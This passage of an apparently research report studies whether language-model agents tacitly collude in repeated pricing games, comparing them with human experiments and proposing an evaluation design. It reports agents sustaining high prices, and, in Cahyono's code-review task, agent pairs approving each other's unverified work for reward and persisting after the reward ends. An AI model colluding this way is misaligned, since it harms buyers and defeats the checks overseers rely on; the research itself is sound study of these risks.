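Experimenters can also separate patience from game length by shrinking the payment for each successive round, which discounts future profits without ending the game. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that when people expected longer interactions at the same discount rate, they defected more and used the grim trigger strategy less. Prompted patience should therefore not be assumed to be equivalent to a continuation probability. The formula is the same for both, but agents with a discount factor of 0.95 in a 1,000-round market play all 1,000 rounds, while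 a continuation probability of 0.95 would end the game after 20 rounds on average.

### Pairs of people learn to collude over 1,200 rounds

The 1,200-round Cournot markets that eventually became collusive had two or three firms, and Friedman, Huck and colleagues rematched the players every 400 rounds. A comment by Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, reports a repeat of the experiment in Heidelberg with two and four firms and fixed groups.

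Each round lasted four seconds, so 1,200 rounds took 80 minutes. The screen showed how many rounds remained, so backward induction predicts no collusion in any round.

The table shows the price index, calculated from the average prices in the comment.

| Rounds | 2 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| 1–400 | −0.14 | −0.44 |
| 401–800 | 0.44 | −0.30 |
| 801–1,200 | 0.45 | −0.28 |
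| 1,151–1,200 | 0.27 | −0.24 |

The average for pairs combines two very different outcomes. Three of the six pairs sustained the monopoly quantity, and the other three settled near the Nash quantity. None of the six four-firm markets became permanently collusive. One came close to the monopoly quantity at about round 800 but later returned to the Nash quantity, and three stayed near the point where price equals cost.

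Extra time helped pairs collude much more than it helped groups of four. Output in the four-firm markets fell for about 600 rounds, then levelled off above the Nash quantity. Slow learning alone is therefore unlikely to explain why larger groups collude less in shorter experiments. The result also fits Martínez-Martínez and Normann's finding that larger groups cooperate less even when the critical discount factor is the same.

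The countdown had at most a mild effect. Prices in the two-firm markets were lower in the last 50 rounds, which could be the start of unravelling or, with only six pairs, noise. Collusion may not have unravelled sooner because firms had little to gain from cheating. A firm that broke the monopoly agreement for one round gained about 153 units of laboratory money, worth roughly a fifth of a euro cent.

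Language model agents don't seem to need hundreds of rounds to collude. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, two patient DeepSeek agents tried out prices for about 75 rounds and then began to settle near 1.79. Counting rounds isn't a good way to compare how long people and agents take to learn, because a person with four seconds per round mostly reacts, while an agent rereads the record and writes out its reasoning each time.

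The amount of history an agent can see limits which punishments it can carry out. An agent that sees only the last 20 rounds can't follow the trigger strategy literally unless it writes the original price cut down in its notes, because the cut disappears from the record after 20 rounds. Matching a rival's last price requires only one round of history, so a short record shouldn't prevent the milder enforcement that GPT-5.2 used. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, agents that saw only the last five periods priced just as high as agents that saw up to 100.

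### Patience written into the prompt

Keppo and colleagues compared their patient agents, which were given a discount factor of 0.95, with "myopic" agents, which were given a discount factor of 0, meaning that only the current round matters. They tested both the DeepSeek agents from earlier sections and agents based on GPT-5-mini.

| Pair | DeepSeek, average price | Relative to Nash | GPT-5-mini, average price | Relative to Nash |
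|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | +22% | 2.31 | +57% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | +10% | 2.00 | +36% |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 1.05 | −29% |

Prices fall from top to bottom for both models, as the theory predicts. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is weaker when one firm is less patient than the other, because the trigger strategy works only if both firms care about the future.

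For the DeepSeek agents, though, the mixed pair's prices may not require collusion. Suppose a patient firm knows that its rival will always choose the most profitable one-round response to its last price. The patient firm can't threaten such a rival, but it can get the rival to charge more by raising its own price. The patient firm's long-run profit is highest at a price of about 1.64, to which the rival's best response is about 1.55. The average of the two is 8 percent above the Nash price.

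In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. The patient agent's price was almost exactly what a far-sighted price leader should charge. The myopic agent charged slightly more than its best response, but this reduced its profit by less than 1 percent. In its written reasoning, the myopic agent mentions pricing slightly below the opponent, which would produce this result without any attempt to cooperate.

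If this explanation is right, most of the 10 percent comes from one agent's patience and not from an understanding between the two. The explanation can't account for the patient pairs, where both agents passed up a price that would have earned them more in the current round.

### Does "care only about this round" test strategy or obedience?

A patient agent might charge a high price because it has worked out that undercutting would cost it future profit. Or it might associate a long horizon with stable prices and a short one with aggressive competition, and price accordingly without considering how its rival would respond. In that case, changing the discount factor would show only that the agent reacts to the instruction.

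The two myopic pairs behaved differently. An agent that cares only about current profit should charge the Nash price when its rival does the same. The DeepSeek pairs did, as we would expect from agents that understood the goal and pursued it competently.

The GPT-5-mini pairs priced far below Nash. At a price of 1.05, each firm earns about 0.023 per round, a tenth of the Nash profit. If one firm raised its price to 1.33 while its rival stayed at 1.05, its profit in that round would more than triple. So these agents weren't maximising current profit, even though that was their only goal.

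In another experiment, Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and the average price fell to 1.04. Myopic agents with the same warning charged 1.03. Telling this model to ignore the future therefore had practically the same effect as telling it not to collude. It may have taken both as instructions to compete as hard as possible. If so, the 29 percent shortfall reflects how the model interprets the instruction to ignore the future, and comparing myopic with patient pairs exaggerates how much concern for the future raises prices.

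The patient agents' reasoning also fits both readings. One DeepSeek agent wrote that its discount factor "stresses future gains" and connected this with avoiding a price war. The agent may have been summarizing a strategic calculation, or the prompt may just have cued the phrase.

Testing discount factors between 0 and 0.95 would be more informative. In the two-firm logit market, the critical discount factor is about 0.10 for a price of 1.60, 0.17 for 1.70, 0.26 for 1.80 and 0.39 for the monopoly price. Above 0.39, more patience doesn't let the firms sustain a higher joint profit. If prices still rose steadily as the stated factor went from 0.6 to 0.95, the agents would probably be responding to the size of the number rather than to what it lets them sustain. This wouldn't be conclusive, since doubts about a rival can make patience matter above the critical level, as they do for people. Keppo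 and colleagues say that outcomes rise with the discount factor, but the conditions they report use only 0 and 0.95.

Tran and Yu's experiments with forced price cuts give stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 was pricing strategically. Telling it to ignore the future lowered its prices and also weakened its response to a rival's cut. The same instruction hardly changed Qwen3-8B's prices. This kind of instruction can therefore change a model's strategy, push its prices below the competitive level or have almost no effect.

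Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by keeping the agent's goal fixed and changing the rule that ends the game. An agent whose goal is to maximize total profit then has to work out that future profit is worth less when the game is likely to end.

### Random and fixed endings in the prisoner's dilemma

Zheng and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and early 2025 under Dal Bó's ending rules: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told each agent in the prompt that it was a student at UCLA and explained the rules much as the experimenters had explained them to people. The agents then played against agents from all six models.

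The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative. The last column is a simple average of the results for the four models from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

| Ending | People | All six models | Without the Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| Continuation probability 0 | 9 | 33 | 9 |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10 | 21 | 16 |
| Continuation probability 1/2 | 27 | 38 | 20 |
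| Exactly 4 rounds | 21 | 24 | 18 |
| Continuation probability 3/4 | 38 | 38 | 14 |

Taken together, the models cooperated more when the game ended at random, as people do. But they also cooperated more when the continuation probability was 0, which makes the game a single round. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to language about the future even when there are no future rounds.

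This result comes mostly from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 100 percent of games with a continuation probability of 0, but in only 37.5 percent of games with exactly one round. Without the Claude models, the advantage of random endings almost disappears, and in games averaging four rounds it reverses. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models in that group, nearly always defected under every rule.

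The models also did not, on average, cooperate more when the continuation probability rose from 1/2 to 3/4, although people did. With these payoffs, that increase crosses both the critical discount factor of 0.54 and the higher threshold of 0.67, which allows for doubts about the partner.

### More likely endings push two models in opposite directions

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, told agents the chance that a prisoner's dilemma game would end after each round. The agents played in tournaments against each other and ten programmed strategies, such as tit for tat. After each of a tournament's five phases, strategies gained or lost copies depending on how well they had done.

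| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperation | GPT-4o-mini, cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The critical discount factor for these payoffs is 0.5, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first two rows but not in the third. Gemini's behaviour closely follows this pattern. GPT-4o-mini became more cooperative when the game was likely to end soon, and was eliminated by the third phase of the tournament.

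Payne and Alloui-Cros also looked at the written reasons for a sample of the moves. When the game had a 75 percent chance of ending, Gemini referred to the time horizon in 146 of 148 cases. GPT-4o-mini did so in only three of ten. In one case, it mentioned the 75 percent chance but still cooperated to build trust in case the game continued.

Each tournament was run only once, and an agent's cooperation rate depends partly on which opponents it meets. Still, a fall from 77 to 2 percent is too large to blame on the opponents. In the shortest games, most matches ended after one round, so the figures mainly show each model's first move. The goal was the same in every tournament, so Gemini's switch is better evidence of reasoning about the future than a switch made after being told to be more or less patient would be.

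### Larger groups in public goods games

In two studies, groups of three or more agents are told the rule for when the game ends. Both use public goods games, in which players pay into a shared pot that is then enlarged and split equally among them.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran four-player, ten-round games with Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, giving each player 20 tokens per round. The largest instruction-tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a continuation probability than when it gave a fixed length. Smaller models contributed about the same under both rules.

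But the largest model didn't defect at the end of a game of fixed length. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the model contributed its usual amount at every sampling temperature except one. People's contributions usually drop in the last round. They also decline throughout the game, by 0.91 tokens per round in the human data that Teo used, whereas the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

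Teo's explanation is that the models recognise a type of game and retrieve a suitable level of cooperation, without working out what the ending implies for each round. This fits the results, but evidence from one model family doesn't show that the explanation holds for others. Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models, many of them more capable than Qwen 2.5, switched to defection in the last round of finite games. More capable models may therefore come closer to backward induction than either people or Qwen 2.5.

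Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran games with ten players using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They told half the groups that the game would last exactly ten rounds and the other half that it would continue indefinitely, but every game stopped after ten rounds. This design is suitable for finding a last-round effect in a large group, but they focus on programmed altruists and on whether players could see each other's contributions, and don't report a separate estimate of the ending rule's effect.

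We can't learn how group size and horizon interact by comparing the two studies. A token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player in the four-player game and 0.3 in the ten-player game. Hu and colleagues' players also carried their wealth from round to round, so the amounts at stake could grow. The Heidelberg markets, which had human players, remain the clearest evidence that a long game helps small groups more than larger ones.

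### A horizon that the agents never saw

Experimenters can draw the wrong conclusion when they know when a game will end but the agents don't. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected an error of this kind in their own earlier work. The original version compared the cooperation of seven language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the prediction from backward induction, which is defection in every round, so high cooperation looked like a departure from equilibrium.

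That version described games of random length, with an upper limit that the players knew. In fact, every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt showed the current round number but gave no information about when the game would end. Agents that don't know of a last round can't reason backwards from it. If they think the game is likely enough to continue, cooperating with a cooperative partner can be an equilibrium. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore withdrew the comparison.

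In the same data, cooperation appeared to fall over time to 76 percent, mostly because of a recording error. Some models used up their limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software counted as defection. Kimi K2 did this in 1,498 of 1,920 decisions. Among valid answers, cooperation fell only from about 95 percent in the first two rounds to about 90 percent in rounds 11 to 15. A reader who believed that the agents knew when the game would end could easily have mistaken the empty answers for backward induction.

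The patient agents in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments didn't know that their market would stop by round 1,000, so their high prices don't show that language models ignore backward induction. The experiments also don't show what the same agents would charge if the prompt announced that round 300 was the last.

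## How do groups of language model agents differ from groups of human subjects?

When Fonseca and Normann put four students in a market, each student had their own guesses about what the others would do. In most of the language model experiments, copies of one model play every firm. The copies' memory also works differently from people's, and their training data probably included descriptions of the human experiments that economists compare them with. Each of these differences could strengthen, weaken or reverse a pattern found in human groups.

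### Copies tend to make the same choice

An agent has no prices to react to in the first round, so its opening price shows what it does by default. In Lee's four-firm experiment, all 220 firms run by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 run by Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at 2.50. Opening prices varied much more among copies of two other models, averaging 1.87 for GPT-5 nano and 2.74 for DeepSeek Flash, each with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

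Similar agents may find it easier to settle on a common price without talking. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites work by Aharon and others which found that models from the same family more often converge on the same choice when they can't communicate. Flint and colleagues also found that large populations of copies became more predictable as they grew.

A shared tendency among firms could weaken the number effect. Suppose each firm charges a high price 77 percent of the time. If firms choose independently, both firms in a pair charge it 59 percent of the time, but all the firms in a group of five do so only 27 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the firms share a tendency that favours the high price 80 percent of the time, and each firm follows it 95 percent of the time. Each firm still charges the high price 77 percent of the time, but both firms in a pair do so 72 percent of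 the time, and all five in the larger group do so 62 percent of the time.

Copies of the same model can also make the same mistake. In four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, every firm kept its price at 3.00, far above the four-firm monopoly price of 2.05, and earned less than half the Nash profit. A firm that alone cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much in that round. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

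Similarity between agents is a disadvantage when firms need to do different things. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that identical learning agents can get stuck in games where players do best by making opposite choices. Some of Fonseca and Normann's human groups took turns charging the lower price, and copies of the same model might find it harder to start taking turns than to settle on a common price.

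### How shared advice could raise prices without punishment

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, modelled two sellers who take pricing advice from the same language model. In each round, a seller charges either a high or a low price. The profits depend on a number $r$ between 1 and 2. With $r=1.5$ they are:

| Seller's own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1.5 |
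| Low | 3.5 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, a seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price. In general the gain is $2-r$. The sellers always follow the advice, which works like this:

1. The model is in a high-price mode with probability $\theta$, its "propensity", and otherwise in a low-price mode. Both sellers get advice from the same mode.
2. Each seller is advised to charge that mode's price with probability $\rho$, the "output fidelity", and the other price otherwise. These errors are independent.
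3. After a batch of rounds, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. The propensity rises if sellers who charged the high price earned more on average than sellers who charged the low one, and falls if they earned less.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.9. A seller who charges the high price then faces a rival who also charges it 82 percent of the time, and earns 2.73 on average. A seller who charges the low price faces a rival charging the high price only 18 percent of the time, and earns 2.27 on average. Retraining therefore pushes the model towards high prices, even though each seller could have earned more by charging less.

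Cao and Hu's condition for the propensity to rise can be written as

$$r\,\big[P(\text{rival high}\mid\text{own high})-P(\text{rival high}\mid\text{own low})\big]\;>\;2-r.$$

The left side is the apparent benefit of tending to charge the same price as the rival, and the right side is the real gain from undercutting. The difference in brackets is largest at $\theta=1/2$, where it equals $(2\rho-1)^2$. This gives the critical fidelity

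$$\rho_c=\frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2},$$

which is about 0.789 when $r$ is 1.5.

The model always ends up recommending low prices when fidelity is below the critical level. Above that level, the outcome depends on the model's starting propensity. With a fidelity of 0.85 and large batches, a model that starts above 0.154 moves to 0.846, and one that starts lower moves to zero. Smaller batches make the outcome more random. In 20 simulations of each batch size, all starting at 0.5, the model became collusive in 15 percent of runs when it was retrained after every round, 70 percent with batches of four, 95 percent with 16 and 100 percent with 64.

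Firms might increase fidelity for ordinary reasons. A low sampling temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, which most businesses want from a pricing tool.

In this model, a seller who ignored the advice would earn more in every round without provoking punishment, so the high prices aren't collusion in Calvano and colleagues' strict sense. They result from a misleading comparison, in which retraining credits the high price with profit that comes from the rival's high price. The laboratory experiments don't test this mechanism, since they don't retrain the model on the sellers' profits.

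Cao and Hu leave open what happens with more than two sellers. A larger group is more likely to include a seller who receives the wrong recommendation, but all the sellers still get advice from the same mode. Their revisedVersion, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, concludes that using several AI providers pushes a market towards competition.

Shared software could also hurt buyers through its errors. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) modelled firms that use predictions about each customer to decide whether to offer a discount, and found that consumers are worse off when the firms' prediction errors are more correlated. One likely reason is that customers wrongly refused a discount by one firm can't get one from the other either.

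### Models differ more than group sizes do

Lee tested how much the choice of model matters by running the four-firm logit market with every single-model group, every two-and-two mixture and one group containing all four models. Each of the 11 compositions had 20 runs of 200 rounds. Lee used each provider's cheapest model and set its reasoning to the lowest available level.

The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds. For a mixed market, the "expected" profit index is the average of the profit indices its models had in single-model markets. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

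| Firms | Price | Price index | Profit index | Expected profit index | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
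| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Four GPT firms captured none of the extra profit available to a cartel, but they weren't competing. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that the firms lost most of their customers. In two other runs, prices fell below cost.

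The differences between models are large compared with the effect of adding firms. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, going from two firms to four lowered the profit index by about 0.34. Replacing four Claude firms with four DeepSeek firms lowered it by 0.55, and replacing them with four GPT firms by 0.94.

People differ from one another, as models do, but a laboratory experiment usually averages over dozens or hundreds of them. An experiment with one model is more like testing the same person many times. More runs improve the estimate for that model but provide little evidence about whether group size would affect another model in the same way.

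Even identical groups can reach very different prices. In half of the DeepSeek markets, prices fell close to or below the Nash price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and in most of the others they settled between 1.6 and 2.2. The agents called both outcomes tacit collusion, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's description of a market.

### Mixing models doesn't reliably lower prices

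Lee's mixed markets had an average profit index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were combined mattered more than whether the market was mixed. Adding Gemini to Claude or DeepSeek raised profits above the expected level, while combining Claude with DeepSeek or GPT lowered them. Profits were furthest below the expected level in the market with one firm of each model.

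Opening prices probably explain much of this pattern. In markets without GPT, prices usually fell for about the first 30 rounds and then stopped changing. Gemini opened at a higher price than the other models and stopped cutting at a higher price, so the whole market tended to end up with high prices. GPT never stopped adjusting its price, and two GPT firms were enough to keep most markets from settling.

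The evidence for each mixture is limited. In Lee's main test, none of the seven differences from the expected level is significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the fully mixed market passes a second test. The effect of combining Gemini and GPT changed sign between the first ten runs and the last ten.

The firm that kept prices high usually didn't earn the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee says the order was the same in the fully mixed market, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

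Gemini usually didn't respond by matching DeepSeek's price. In the first 30 rounds of all its markets, a Gemini firm that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round about half the time. Later, Gemini firms did so only 22 percent of the time, and Claude firms 18 percent. These firms seem to have kept their prices high mainly because they stopped adjusting them, with little punishing of undercutting. Lee didn't force any price cuts, so we don't know how the firms would have responded to a larger cut.

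With two Gemini and two Claude firms, buyers did about as badly as they would have under a cartel. In the fully mixed market, they did almost as well as at the Nash price. So using several providers can protect buyers, as Cao and Hu predict, but some combinations leave them worse off. Lee used a single prompt. Fish and colleagues found that a prompt's wording can change prices a lot, and Bichler and colleagues found the same for the way firms deploy a model. The ranking of these four models may therefore not hold with other prompts or deployments.

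In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) also found that mixing models did little to prevent collusion. Two firms with different costs decided how much of two products to make, and colluded by each taking over one product. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of production exceeded the Nash benchmark.

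| Same model | Score | Different models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

The average score was 2.98 for pairs of the same model and 3.22 for mixed pairs, with 15 runs per pair. The models differ less here than in Lee's experiment, but half of all runs reached the maximum score, which could hide differences. The score also can't distinguish an understanding between the firms from a habit of making whatever is cheapest to produce.

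Collusion breaks down in some groups that mix different kinds of agents. Keppo and colleagues found that it survived between language models of different sizes, but not between a language model and a Q-learning program.

### An agent's record takes the place of experience

People carry what they learn from one market to the next, which is why the number effect grew over Martínez-Martínez and Normann's sessions. Agents usually start each market with no record of earlier ones, so they may never develop such patterns.

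Within a market, the record can keep collusion going after the reason for it has disappeared. Cahyono tested this in a task where two agents repeatedly check each other's code. Each agent may approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs are far too long for the message channel, so the only way to follow the rule is to reject everything. But approving good work earns a reward, and pairs often start approving each other's work from summaries. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents do this.

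After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under different conditions, using 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which the pairs colluded.

| Change to the pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
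| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops and one agent is replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues and one agent is replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues and both agents are replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to maintain it. Fonseca and Normann's groups similarly kept prices high after they could no longer chat.

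Replacing one agent didn't change the behaviour of the other. After the reward was removed, the remaining agent still approved unverified work in 73, 99 or 56 percent of its decisions, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. With the reward still on, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents resumed colluding more often in pairs with one experienced agent than they started colluding in pairs of new agents. Collusion also returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

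Wiping the agents' entire memory ended collusion for every model, but deleting parts of it had mixed results. Without the past chat, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, Gemini colluded in 45 percent of episodes, and DeepSeek kept colluding as before. Once the message channel was fixed so that complete logs could fit, the agents read the logs and rejected nearly all of the faulty work that Cahyono had planted.

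A cartel might be less persistent than collusion between agents who approve each other's work. Approving a partner's work usually benefits an agent, so neither has a reason to stop, whereas a firm in a cartel can profit by undercutting the others. A new firm in a pricing market might also start colluding sooner, because most of these experiments show agents past prices, from which a newcomer could learn how the others behaved. Cahyono piloted two market settings, but new agents didn't start from competitive prices, so the results couldn't distinguish persistent collusion from ordinary inertia.

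Theory gives another reason to expect the length of the record to matter. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, studied firms that respond to a limited number of recent public signals. The firm doing worst is the most likely to try something new, so outcomes last when even that firm does well. Giving firms a longer record never lowers the minimum payoff that this process selects, and can raise it. But these firms learn by testing beliefs over many rounds, and language model agents may not behave like them. Bichler and colleagues' agents didn't need a long record to charge high prices.

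### Agents may already know the expected result

Unlike most student subjects, a language model has probably read many times that two firms tend to collude and four don't. It may therefore repeat this finding in an experiment instead of responding to the market.

Familiarity could also raise prices. Cao and Hu suggest that business writing about the benefits of coordinated pricing makes models strongly inclined to coordinate from the start, but they assume this without testing it. As indirect support, they cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which models cooperated about 98 percent of the time when the game was described as a real business situation, but 37 percent of the time when it was set in an imaginary world. The incentives were identical, so the description caused the difference. People respond to descriptions too, and this result doesn't show that the models were recalling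 a particular text.

Agents show little sign of remembering the answer to the logit market, although its numbers have been public since 2020. Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both well above the published benchmarks. Memory of a general pattern, such as prices falling as the number of firms rises, would be much harder to detect.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that agents respond to consequences. When a prompt prohibited collusion, the average score fell only from 3.10 to 3.02, and it rose for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. When an automated monitor issued warnings and took between 35 and 100 percent of a colluding firm's profit for the round, the score fell to 1.82, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 to 6 percent. But the monitored agents also received a notice about their status every round, so repeated reminders may account for part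 of the change.

Familiar results are least useful for telling recall from reasoning when economic theory predicts them too. Orzen's market would be a better test, because single-round theory can predict higher prices there with more firms. As firms were added, an agent following the textbook rule that more firms mean lower prices would lower its price, while one that worked out its best price for a single round would raise it.

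### People and models under the same rules

Most comparisons between people and agents combine results from different markets, with different instructions and information. Lee mentions work by Werner and by Kasberger et al. that compares algorithms with people in oligopoly experiments, but direct comparisons of people with language models are still rare.

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) put language models in the same pricing game as human sellers. At the start of each of five repeated games, a seller chose a complete rule for setting its prices. With reasoning turned on, GLM-5 produced higher prices than any other group of models or people, which might mean that better reasoning leads to more collusion. But this was the highest result among several models, so it doesn't show that language models in general collude more than people. Sellers also couldn't change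 their rule during a game after a rival undercut them, whereas most of the agents in this report choose a new price every round.

Averaging over several models can also make them look more human than they are. In Zheng and colleagues' longest games with random endings, the match between models and people depended entirely on the two Claude models.

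## How can an evaluation test these effects?

Most experiments with language models change one or two features of a market, and they differ in their models, prompts and number of rounds. So we can't combine them to find out whether talk helps four agents collude more than it helps two, or whether hiding prices matters less in a large group. *CollabSim* (2026) varied group size, visibility and communication with the same agents, but in collaborative tasks instead of price competition.

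This report therefore proposes a single evaluation that varies all four factors in one market. Most of its parts come from published experiments, but the design's figures, including its statistical power and cost, are this report's own calculations.

### One market, four factors

The firms set prices in the logit market for at least 60 rounds. Each agent's goal is to maximize its total profit, and it keeps notes and a record of past rounds. It also gets a table showing the profit it would earn at different combinations of its own and its rivals' prices. Hanaki and Masiliūnas gave their human participants a table like this, but in most language model studies, agents have to discover demand for themselves. The table makes it less likely that an agent sets a high price only because it failed to find a better one.

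| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of firms | 2, 3, 4 or 6 |
| What a firm sees of its rivals | nothing; their prices; their prices and profits |
| Communication | none; two short messages from each firm before every pricing decision |
| After round 60 | the market closes; each further round has a 0.25 chance; each further round has a 0.95 chance |

Two messages per round let firms answer each other, which seems to matter for people, since conversation raised their prices more than announcements did.

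The firms know the ending rule from the start, and every market reaches round 60, so researchers can compare the prices in that round directly. The next table shows the highest price index that the trigger strategy can sustain in round 60.

| Chance of another round | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms | 6 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
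| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row is the most useful. When the game will probably end soon, an agent that weighs the gain from undercutting against the likely punishment should charge less in larger groups, while an agent that merely associates short games with low prices has no reason to lower its price as the group grows.

### Why about a third of the cells is enough

Crossing all the factors gives 72 combinations of settings, or cells. A full design would allow 71 independent comparisons. Eight of them measure the average effect of a single factor, 23 measure how two factors combine, and 40 measure how three or four combine. Theory and the human experiments provide little basis for predicting the results of those 40.

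The evaluation starts from a standard condition with visible prices, no messages and a 0.95 chance of each further round. Researchers then create five variants, each changing one setting. They run the standard condition and every variant at all four group sizes, for a total of 24 cells. Two more cells combine messages with hidden prices, for groups of two and four, because messages may be most useful to firms that can't see each other's prices.

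These 26 cells show the effect of every factor at every group size. More cells would be needed to show, for example, whether messages help less when the firms know which round is last. Bichler and colleagues, who had many more features of an agent's deployment to consider, also judged a full crossing infeasible.

### Checks before the first round

1. Researchers compute the Nash and monopoly prices separately for each group size. With six firms they are 1.30 and 2.13.
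2. They ask each model about the rules, such as how many rivals it has, what it will see and how likely round 61 is. They ask in separate calls, so the questions can't affect how the agents play. Human participants answer the same questions before they start.
3. They check that each model can find a profitable price. Tran and Yu put an agent against a rival that always charged the monopoly price, where the best reply is 1.66. The open model gpt-oss-20b earned all of the available profit, while Qwen3-32B earned only 68 percent of it. Against five rivals at the six-firm monopoly price, the best reply is 1.58.
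4. They describe the ending rule as a fact about the market and keep the goal the same in every cell. Agents also have to know the rule for it to affect their reasoning. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for instance, ended their markets after 50 rounds but did not tell the agents.
5. They write five versions of the prompt and use each one in a fifth of the markets in every cell. The versions differ in wording, currency scale, production cost and the highest price allowed. The price cap needs to vary because new agents in a pilot by Cahyono opened near the cap they were shown. One version uses neutral language, with no mention of firms or prices.

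Using every version in every cell requires no extra markets. If the price index depends strongly on the currency scale, the agents are probably anchoring. If the number effect appears in every version except the neutral one, the agents may be repeating claims about markets from their training data.

### Extra markets that isolate a cause

One set of markets keeps incentives constant as the group grows. In the logit market, researchers can do this by making each firm's sales depend on the average of its rivals instead of their sum:

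$$q_i=\frac{u_i}{u_i+\bar u_{-i}+1},\qquad u_i=e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}$$

Here $\bar u_{-i}$ is the average of $u_j$ over firm $i$'s rivals. The Nash price, the monopoly price and the critical discount factor are then the same as in the ordinary two-firm market, whatever the group size. Any remaining effect of group size can't come from a bigger temptation to undercut. It could still come from strategic uncertainty, or from one firm acting alone punishing a cheat less in a larger group.

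In a second set of runs, the placebo, agents meet new rivals every round and so have nobody to punish or reward later. Unlike telling agents to ignore the future, this leaves their goal unchanged. A pool of 12 agents works for every group size because it divides evenly into groups of two, three, four or six.

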